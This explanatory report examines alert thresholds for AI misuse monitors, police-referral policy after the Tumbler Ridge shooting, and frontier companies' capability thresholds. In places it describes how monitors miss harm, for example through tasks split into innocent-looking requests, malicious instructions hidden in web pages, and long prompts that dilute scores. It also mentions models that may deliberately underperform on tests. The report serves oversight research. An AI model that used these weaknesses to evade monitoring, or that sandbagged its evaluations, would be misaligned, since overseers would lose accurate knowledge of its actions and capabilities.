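Reflection AI's monitor also screens for cyberattacks, but in long AI agent sessions, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless sessions, because a single false flag can interrupt a session. At that threshold, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation within a session.

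The 5 percent and the 93.1 percent can't go into the same precision calculation, because one counts sessions and the other counts pieces of sessions. Alfano and colleagues also give matching figures from the test data:

| Unit | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 93.1% | 10.83% |
| Trace | 94.1% | 5.44% |

If 1 trace in 100,000 were harmful, the rates in the second row would mean about 5,800 false alarms for every harmful trace caught. With a cap of 1 percent instead of 5, the monitor would flag 0.98 percent of harmless traces, but recall would fall to 80.2 percent.

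The false positive rate is higher for chunks mainly because the monitor flagged 21 percent of the harmless chunks inside harmful traces, compared with 0.8 percent of the chunks in wholly harmless traces. Some of the flags in harmful traces may have been right, since Alfano and colleagues found on inspection that many of the supposedly harmless chunks appeared to be harmful.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the results

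A developer who chooses a threshold and reports results on the same data can make a monitor look better than it will be in use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured this effect on artificial records of AI agents at work. They gave a monitor credit if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm, and they aimed to keep false positives to 10 percent of harmless records.

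For harmful projects that users had split into innocent-looking requests, choosing the threshold beforehand rather than after seeing the results reduced the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average, and from 43 to 21 percent for one monitor. Average recall hardly changed. A stricter threshold can remove a premature flag so that the next one comes at the right moment, and someone who has seen the results can pick the threshold where this happens most often. A stricter threshold never improves recall, so the best threshold for recall is the loosest one the cap allows.

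The fixed thresholds also missed the target false positive rate of 10 percent, with actual rates ranging from 1.3 to 13 percent in the main comparison. The monitor at 1.3 percent caught 54 percent of harmful records, compared with 86 percent when Pramod and colleagues chose its threshold on the test data. They had set the fixed thresholds on just 58 harmless records, so each threshold depended on the six or so highest scores, and many scores were tied.

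Some monitors couldn't meet the target with any threshold. These monitors score each step from 1 to 10, and no threshold can separate records with the same score. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages, one monitor gave the top score to 63 percent of harmless records. A monitor for rare harms needs much finer scores than this, because even a 10 percent false positive rate would mean ten million false alarms on the illustrative day.

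### Precision at a realistic base rate

Pramod and colleagues avoid reporting precision, because harmful cases are far more common in a benchmark than in actual use. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, instead recalculates precision for several assumed base rates. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study, which tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. About half of the study's 2,332 artificial messages were harmful. The table shows results for English messages in two of the six categories.

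| Category | Precision in the test | Lower bound if 1% are harmful | Lower bound if 5% are harmful | Lower bound if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 95.7% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Payment fraud | 100% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |

The lower bounds on precision combine the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false positive rate. For payment fraud, the service flagged none of about 115 harmless messages, but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2 percent. If 1 message in 100,000 were harmful, the lower bound would be about 0.02 percent. Only a much larger sample of harmless messages could show whether nearly all flags would be right or nearly all wrong.

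The same study includes a clear example of a threshold set too high. For English messages about gambling, the service gave every harmful message a higher risk score than every harmless one, but it recommended action on only 86 percent of the harmful messages. A lower threshold would have caught the rest with no false alarms in this test.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A threshold is a score on one detector's scale, and its false positive rate depends on how harmless conversations score. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 0.1 percent of them. If harmless conversations in another language score half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold flags 0.48 percent. If all 100 million daily conversations were in that language, false alarms would rise from 100,000 to 480,000 a day.

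Reflection AI's monitor shows differences larger than this. Alfano and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and applied it to harmless sessions from several sources:

| Source of harmless sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Public collection of coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Artificial sessions made for training and testing | 2.5% |
| Sessions from deployment | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data supplier | 9.6% |
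| Gray Swan, a security testing company | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points. Even without that figure, a company that had tested only on artificial sessions would have expected fewer than half the false alarms it got in deployment.

The evidence that false alarm rates differ by language is weaker. In Tuzhykov's study, the service flagged 1.3 percent of harmless English messages, 4.3 percent of harmless messages originally written in Ukrainian, and 0.8 percent of harmless messages translated from English into Ukrainian. All seven of the original Ukrainian messages it wrongly flagged closely imitated a harmful one. The higher rate may therefore come from how those messages were written rather than from the language.

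Some groups of users face more false alarms than others in any language. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless security questions, so a security professional would be wrongly flagged about ten times as often as other programmers. Recall also varies between groups. The service that Tuzhykov tested caught 95 percent of messages from perpetrators but only 64 percent of third-party reports of harm in progress, which a platform for young people might consider among the most important messages to catch.

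An alert threshold can fail when conversations are long. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that averages its scores over the whole text. It missed 14 percent of short attacks. In very long prompts it missed 99 percent, because the harmless text diluted the average. Another probe, which adds up the highest scores in the text, caught every long attack but flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts, compared with 1 percent of short harmless ones.

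A new model version can also change the scores. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe and a new threshold. A text classifier can stay in place, but the new model may write differently. Tuzhykov found 94 percent recall on messages written by Claude and 68 percent on messages written by Qwen, although the Qwen sample had only 28 harmful messages. Companies that buy a detector have even less control over the scores. The service in that study had new releases almost daily, and 3.2 percent of messages did not get the same decision in all three runs of the same release.

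A company can correct for much of this before a monitor affects anyone by running it in the background on live traffic and recording what it would have flagged. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with Anthropic's newest system. When a harm is very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the company can estimate the false positive rate without reading the flagged conversations. At a rate of 0.1 percent, 15,000 conversations produce about 15 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 50 percent. The company could repeat this for every major language and every new model.

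Recall is much harder to check, since the company would need realistic harmful examples in each language. Suppose harmless conversations in one language score half a standard deviation higher and harmful ones score the same as before. If the company raises the threshold to bring false alarms back to 0.1 percent, recall in that language falls from 90 to 78 percent, and the company could not detect the drop from the count of flags.

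## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

The threshold for reporting a user to the police should be higher than the threshold for refusing to answer, because a wrongful report can put someone in jail. How much higher depends on how often people who write about violence go on to commit it, which nobody knows. OpenAI had to choose a threshold anyway, and lowered it after deciding not to report a user who later killed eight people.

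### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees then read the conversations, according to Van Dort's law journal article *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Some thought the user intended real violence and urged senior managers to alert the police (The Peak, *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*). OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

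On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Once her name was public, OpenAI found her second account and gave it to the police. On 26 February O'Leary wrote to the Canadian government that the revised criteria would lead to a referral.

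The main revision is that a user no longer has to mention all three of an attack's target, means and timing before OpenAI will make a referral. This makes sense because someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot the date. But OpenAI still requires the risk to be "imminent", and this attack came almost eight months after the ban. Reviewers who took the word literally would have been right to reject the case in June 2025, so under the new criteria they would refer it only if they now read "imminent" more loosely.

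O'Leary says the work on the new criteria took place "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had probably loosened its criteria before the attack. The letter doesn't mention a review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have led OpenAI to report this one in time. A company that lowers its referral threshold should reread the cases that fell just short of the old one, which takes little work because reviewers have already identified them.

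### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more suits followed on 2 September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September to recover public money spent on policing, health care and a new school. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts the province's case as the 38th in that court.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's leaders refused. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September complaints blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. In a December court filing, OpenAI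 also denied that Altman was involved.

If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators recognised the danger and someone overruled them, so a lower threshold would not have helped unless company leaders also had to follow it. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied the threshold as intended and it was too high. No court has ruled on which account is true. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* gives 11 February 2027 as the hearing date for OpenAI's request to dismiss the cases.

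The suits also argue that OpenAI had a legal duty to report. They rely on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill a woman. Sharma notes that no court has applied the *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty, and that the attacker never mentioned the school or any plaintiff in more than 10,000 messages.

OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures support OpenAI's case that the chatbot behaved well, but they also suggest a way the company could have detected her. Very few users can have had 1,800 prompts refused, so a running count of each user's refusals might have identified her even if no single conversation did. OpenAI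 announced a similar measure in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with users who are fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

### What one missed attack can show

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that OpenAI's old criteria could miss a real attacker and suggests why, but it doesn't show how often that happened. Even if a company's criteria caught nine attackers out of ten, the public would hear mainly about the one they missed, because attacks that police prevent may never make the news.

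The case also can't show how many innocent people a lower threshold would affect, because outsiders see only the attack and not how many other users had equally alarming conversations. If OpenAI bans 20 accounts a year for such conversations and one of the users goes on to attack, reporting all 20 would seem an easy choice. If it bans 20,000, the police would have to investigate 19,999 harmless people to find the attacker.

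Knowing how a decision turned out makes it harder to judge fairly. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of a separate group, who were told that the flood had happened, found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Asking people to consider other ways events could have turned out did not significantly change their judgments.

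OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today has the same weakness, because the people who made it knew what the user had done. A fairer test would be to disguise the June 2025 conversations, mix them with conversations from a few hundred other banned accounts, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which accounts they would report. If they chose the attacker's account but also half of the others, the new criteria would work less well than O'Leary's letter suggests.

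The employees who reportedly wanted to alert the police in June 2025 did not know what would happen later, so their concern is some evidence that the danger was visible at the time. To judge how strong that evidence is, we would need to know how many other users they wanted to report and what those users went on to do.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues that people should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. This avoids hindsight, but a company can faithfully follow a bad rule, so people should also judge the rule on the evidence available when the company adopted it. A rule to report users only when they reveal the target, means and timing looks too strict even by that standard.

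### Predicting very rare violence

Attackers often reveal their plans beforehand. The US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 American school attacks from 1974 to 2000, and found that in about four fifths of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning it. Few of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. This suggests that companies should take disturbing conversations seriously even without an explicit threat. But the study covered only people who carried out attacks, so it can't show how many people talk in the same way and never attack anyone.

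The next table shows how much that matters. It assumes that a chatbot has 500 million users, that 80 percent of users planning an attack discuss it with the chatbot, and that 1 in 10,000 of the other users writes something that looks just as alarming, perhaps out of anger or for a novel.

| Users planning an attack | Planners who discuss it | Other users who sound the same | Chance that an alarming user is planning an attack |
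|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 400 | 50,000 | 1 in 126 |
| 1 in 10 million | 40 | 50,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4 | 50,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

Formal tools for predicting violence do better than this, but mainly because people use them on groups in which violence is common. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of nearly 25,000 people, mostly prisoners and psychiatric patients. Of those whom the violence-prediction tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41 percent later committed a violent offence. If used on ordinary chatbot users, the same tools would be wrong about nearly everyone they flagged.

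Explicit details don't reliably show whether a user will cause harm either. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police for allegedly claiming to own a rifle and to have the company's chief executive "in his sights". He told a newspaper he was joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. That user named a target and a weapon, while the Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently never named the school. In the same article, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current models can't reliably tell hypothetical talk from talk that will lead to harm.

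Threat assessors therefore look beyond a person's words and ask whether they have a weapon, a grievance or a history of violence, and whether they have begun to prepare. Most of this information is outside the chat. An AI company can't check gun licences or ask a school about a student, but the police sometimes can. A referral could then work like the first stage of a two-stage detector, with police quietly checking records before any officer visits the person.

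### Where would the cost rule put the threshold?

At $10 million per death, an attack that kills eight people costs $80 million. If police who receive a warning prevent half of such attacks, reporting a real attacker saves $40 million on average. If a wrongful referral costs $50,000 in police time and harm to the user, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 800 chance of carrying out an attack. In the table, the company would then report all 50,400 alarming users if 1 in a million users is planning an attack, and none of them if the rate is 1 in 10 million.

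A threshold of 1 in 800 is far lower than most people's idea of a credible risk. One reason to set it higher is that police may not be able to do much. If they prevented only one attack in 20, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 80. Another reason is that some wrongful referrals cost far more than $50,000. Van Dort mentions the danger of a violent confrontation between police and a startled person. Police who receive hundreds of false alarms may also stop taking referrals seriously, as overloaded reviewers do.

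If the police responded to a referral only by quietly checking records, a wrongful referral would do less harm, which would justify a lower threshold. The objection that hundreds of harmless people lose their privacy for each attacker found would still apply. The policy could also backfire if users with violent thoughts, knowing that the police might read their messages, stopped confiding in a chatbot that would have urged them to get help.

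### What is known about the new criteria?

OpenAI's referrals to police averaged about two a day between July and September 2026. The company has not said how many users they were drawn from, which countries' police received them, or how many led to charges. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria increased the number.

The company wrote that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his conditional release on 13 August. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the more than 200 made from July onwards. He denies guilt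 through his lawyer, who objects that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The other story concerned cyberstalking in Florida, and neither story shows how often referrals are justified.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will contain. The most useful would be the number of extra referrals due to the new criteria and what police found when they investigated them. Suppose the old criteria would have produced 100 referrals, 20 of them well founded, while the new ones produce 200, of which 25 are well founded. One in eight of all referrals is then well founded, but only one in 20 of the extra referrals is, and this second figure is the one to compare with the threshold. OpenAI could identify the extra referrals by having reviewers record, for each referral, whether the old criteria would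 also have required it.

"Well founded" needs a definition too. If a user doesn't attack anyone after a police visit, the visit may have prevented an attack or there may never have been a plan. Whether police found a weapon or preparations would be a better measure, though still imperfect. OpenAI should also publish how many people it wrongly reported, as far as it can find out, and what happened to them.

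Counting misses is harder. The company could check the names of known attackers against its accounts, as it did after Tumbler Ridge, and report how many it had flagged, banned or never noticed. Audits of unflagged conversations would help show how many alarming users the detectors overlook, but not which of those users will become violent.

### Should the law require companies to report?

American law lets a company give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. As Van Dort explains, the law doesn't require this, and Canadian law is similar. The European Union's Digital Services Act does require large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about suspected serious threats to life or safety.

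Supporters of a duty to report object to leaving the decision to companies. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants mandatory reporting because the only people who examine the safety systems also profit from them. The family of a girl badly wounded at Tumbler Ridge has asked the court to order OpenAI to alert police whenever its systems identify a "real-world risk of violence", according to O'Brien and Khan in *OpenAI Back in Court Over Canada School Shooter's Use of ChatGPT*.

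Geist fears that low reporting standards would expose innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also expects the same standards to spread to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would first require companies to publish their criteria and yearly disclosure totals, then have the government develop common rules if the criteria prove too strict. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026), worries that strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

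A duty to report credible and imminent threats would probably not have changed what happened at Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had already looked for such a threat and concluded there was none. Van Dort concedes that a reporting law may not resolve cases like this. To make a difference, the law would have to lower the threshold for reporting or give the decision to someone else. Van Dort suggests having companies send threats flagged by their algorithms to a tipline, and having independent experts decide which ones the police should see.

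Van Dort takes the American law on child sexual abuse material as a model. Companies that learn of such material must report it to a national clearing house, which forwards the reports to the police. Large companies that fail to report it face fines of up to $850,000 for a first violation and more for later ones. OpenAI made about 700 reports a day to the clearing house in the first half of 2026, compared with two referrals a day for violence.

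Child abuse reporting is a limited guide because an abusive image is itself illegal. A reviewer only has to recognise the image, whereas a reviewer of violent conversations has to predict what somebody will do. Applying the same fines to violence would also encourage companies to report almost any alarming user. Suppose a company were fined $850,000 for each attacker it failed to report and nothing for a needless report, and each report cost $100 in staff time. It would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 8,500 chance of carrying out an attack. That includes all the alarming users in the first two rows of the table. If violence reports became as common as child abuse reports, and an officer spent one day on each, OpenAI's reports alone would occupy more than 1,100 officers.

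An expert tipline would be more practical if companies sent it only cases where human reviewers had confirmed the alarm and banned the user. That would have included the Tumbler Ridge account. Whether the tipline could handle the reports depends on how many users OpenAI bans for violence, which is one reason to follow Geist and require publication first. But publication would not remove the company's conflict of interest, so it is a poor substitute for an independent decision in borderline cases.

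A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for threats. The child abuse law applies only once a company has actual knowledge, and does not require it to search. A similar law on violence would put the heaviest burden on companies that monitor conversations carefully. The lawsuits could have the same effect, since British Columbia claims, among other things, that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and then did so carelessly. Requiring every company to monitor would remove that incentive, but it would also make surveillance of private conversations compulsory. The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that this is "probably a bridge too far".

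## How do frontier AI companies decide that a model is too capable?

A capability threshold applies to a whole model, whereas an alert or a police referral concerns one conversation or one person. If a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it therefore has to strengthen the model's protections or withhold the model from everyone. Companies mostly define these thresholds in words, and their tests often can't show whether a model meets the definition. In several such cases, Anthropic and OpenAI have assumed that the model does.

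### What the thresholds contain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a model that reaches High only with strong safeguards. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause a catastrophe, or replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help |
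| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful software flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times their cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Equals a good mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

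OpenAI and Anthropic both judge how much a model helps with weapons by comparing it with older technology. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If they compared each model with its predecessor instead, every model might add only a little, and none would ever cross the threshold.

Only the thresholds for AI research contain numbers that a company could compare with a measurement. The thresholds for weapons depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", though Anthropic does give a scale for the worst case, which is new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. None of the thresholds in the table includes a probability of harm.

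The two companies also disagree about which abilities matter. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026 without explaining why. Cyber operations had been an ability under assessment but never a formal category. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whereas OpenAI would halt development over them.

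Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks if its help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to a risk threshold than anything in the table, but the framework gives no figure for the expected harm.

### Twice as fast or five times as fast?

Anthropic counts the pace of AI progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, so models' effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year rather than 18-fold, because the two ninefold gains multiply.

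One test for OpenAI's Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. On the scale of Anthropic's example, that pace would mean growth of about 59,000-fold in a year. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's, unless it first met OpenAI's other test by building a research agent better than any human scientist.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the multiple. Under a rule Anthropic spelled out in July 2026, the pace of progress must be double both the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI and the pace it would expect now without such help. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 10 points a year on some index, and progress without AI would since have slowed to 6. A pace of 12 would be twice what Anthropic would expect without AI, but only 1.2 times the earlier record, so the threshold would not be crossed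 until the pace reached 20. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown might not start one. Automation must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, since a company could speed up by hiring people or buying chips.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough calculation. Progress comes from computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power matter equally in that work, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace of progress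 would take four to nine times as much labour. A company that waited for that doubling before acting would already have changed radically inside. OpenAI's High level, equivalent to an assistant for every researcher, should come much earlier.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies its limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage to a single incident. The law covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, using that phrase instead of a numeric probability. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

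OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than Californian law's threshold for catastrophe, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but would not meet OpenAI's definition, although OpenAI has other safety measures for smaller harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest dangers, such as threats to humanity's existence, and addresses the Californian definition in a separate document.

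The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets companies set the numbers. A company that signs it must write down the criteria it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the most serious risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The company must add a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so two companies could follow it, test identical models and reach opposite conclusions.

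### Safety margins and early warnings

A company needs a safety margin because models keep improving after a test and testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes its 2024 admission that some of its tests were not designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict the effect of a sixfold increase. Anthropic dropped the figure and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This was more honest, but it left outsiders with nothing to check.

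A fixed margin also gives less warning as progress speeds up. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, but at double that pace it lasts only five. A company that wants the same amount of warning would have to widen its margin when its models start to accelerate research.

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning score below its threshold for a dangerous ability. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the early-warning score for cyberattacks. Google concluded that a successor might cross the threshold within months, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed it. An early-warning score works well if the test can still measure improvement beyond that score, but badly if models go from failing nearly every task to passing nearly every task between one release and the next.

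A model might also deliberately do badly in tests. If OpenAI suspects this, its framework lets it use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

### Who has to prove what?

When tests are inconclusive, the verdict depends on the starting assumption. Under their precautionary rule, companies assume that a model has the dangerous ability until tests rule it out. A scientist testing a drug usually starts by assuming that it does nothing, and gives up this assumption only on strong evidence. Applied to AI, this would mean treating a model as harmless until tests proved it dangerous. The trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq was closer to the companies' rule, because the vaccine could pass only if the upper confidence bound on its risk was low enough.

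Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if at least 20 percent of novices can complete a key laboratory task with its help, and it tests the model with 50 novices. If the company requires proof of danger before adding safeguards, at the usual 5 percent significance level, it adds them only when 16 or more novices succeed. If it requires proof of safety before leaving safeguards out, at the same level, it adds them unless 5 or fewer succeed. When 6 to 15 succeed, the test proves neither danger nor safety, so the decision depends on which proof the company requires.

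| True success rate with the model | Chance of safeguards if the company needs proof of danger | Chance of safeguards if it needs proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 38% |
| 15% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 20% (the threshold) | 3% | 95% |
| 30% | 43% | 99.9% |

A company that adds safeguards only after proof of danger would release more than half of the models in the bottom row without them. If it instead required proof of safety before omitting safeguards, it would almost never release those models unprotected, but it would also raise false alarms, putting safeguards on 38 percent of models whose true rate is only half the threshold.

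A bigger trial would reduce these errors. With 200 novices, the company would put unnecessary safeguards on only about 1 percent of models with a true rate of 10 percent. But trials with people in laboratories are slow, and developers replace their models within months.

Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. For biology, the main safeguard is a classifier that blocks dangerous conversations. Anthropic's newest design refuses about 0.05 percent of live traffic and needs little extra computing power, so a company loses little by applying it to a model that turns out not to need it. A false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level would stop development altogether. The same rule is therefore much harder to follow at that level, and a company will be most tempted to ask for proof of danger where a false alarm would disrupt its work most.

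### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, it could release a model that was far enough from the thresholds or had the stronger set of safeguards it calls ASL-3. In May 2025 the company could no longer show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was far enough from the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. It released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers, access controls and better protection against theft.

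Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protection against theft so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from a theft. That argument is reasonable for biological risks, but the change shows that a company can meet its own requirement partly by changing what the requirement covers, even if the threshold stays the same.

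More testing has not settled the question, and Anthropic (2026) calls the situation a "zone of ambiguity" in a post explaining its new policy. The company wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either, because the tests measure knowledge and an attack also takes laboratory skill. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

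The precaution had one drawback that Anthropic did not foresee. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company has a weak case for asking others to do anything expensive when it can report only that it has failed to rule out a danger.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but Version 3.0 removed that promise.

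Anthropic gave three reasons. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. And a single company might be unable to build the safeguards it would need for more capable models. RAND, for example, thinks it is currently impossible to protect a model against the most capable state attackers, and that a company would need help from the national security services. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and the world could end up less safe.

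The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards for biological weapons. For higher thresholds, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It will delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safeguards and it needs the delay to match them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and grades its own progress on those goals.

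Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have cost the company money, so it would have shown the world that the danger was real. A risk report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then defends the release would have much less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything in return, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

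But they also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They still ask why Anthropic, if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem, has not pushed harder for regulation.

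Another argument for the change is that, under the old policy, a company that declared a threshold crossed might have had to stop work, which gave it a strong reason to find that its model fell just short. If crossing the threshold leads only to reports and more security research, the company has less reason to deny it. This is an advantage, but it comes from weakening the consequences of crossing the threshold. It would be better to keep the serious consequence and have someone outside the company decide whether the model has crossed. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties would be best placed to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

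The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had kept the risk of misaligned goals acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with the much higher one about doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a company that moves a threshold as its models approach it makes the same mistake as an operator who changes an alert threshold after seeing inconvenient data.

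### OpenAI's Critical rating

In 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its most advanced models, and rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra accordingly. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results that it considers consistent with that rating. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done.

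The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The test also covered a single network, while one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires a model to find flaws in many real systems. The results better fit the other definition, which covers carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

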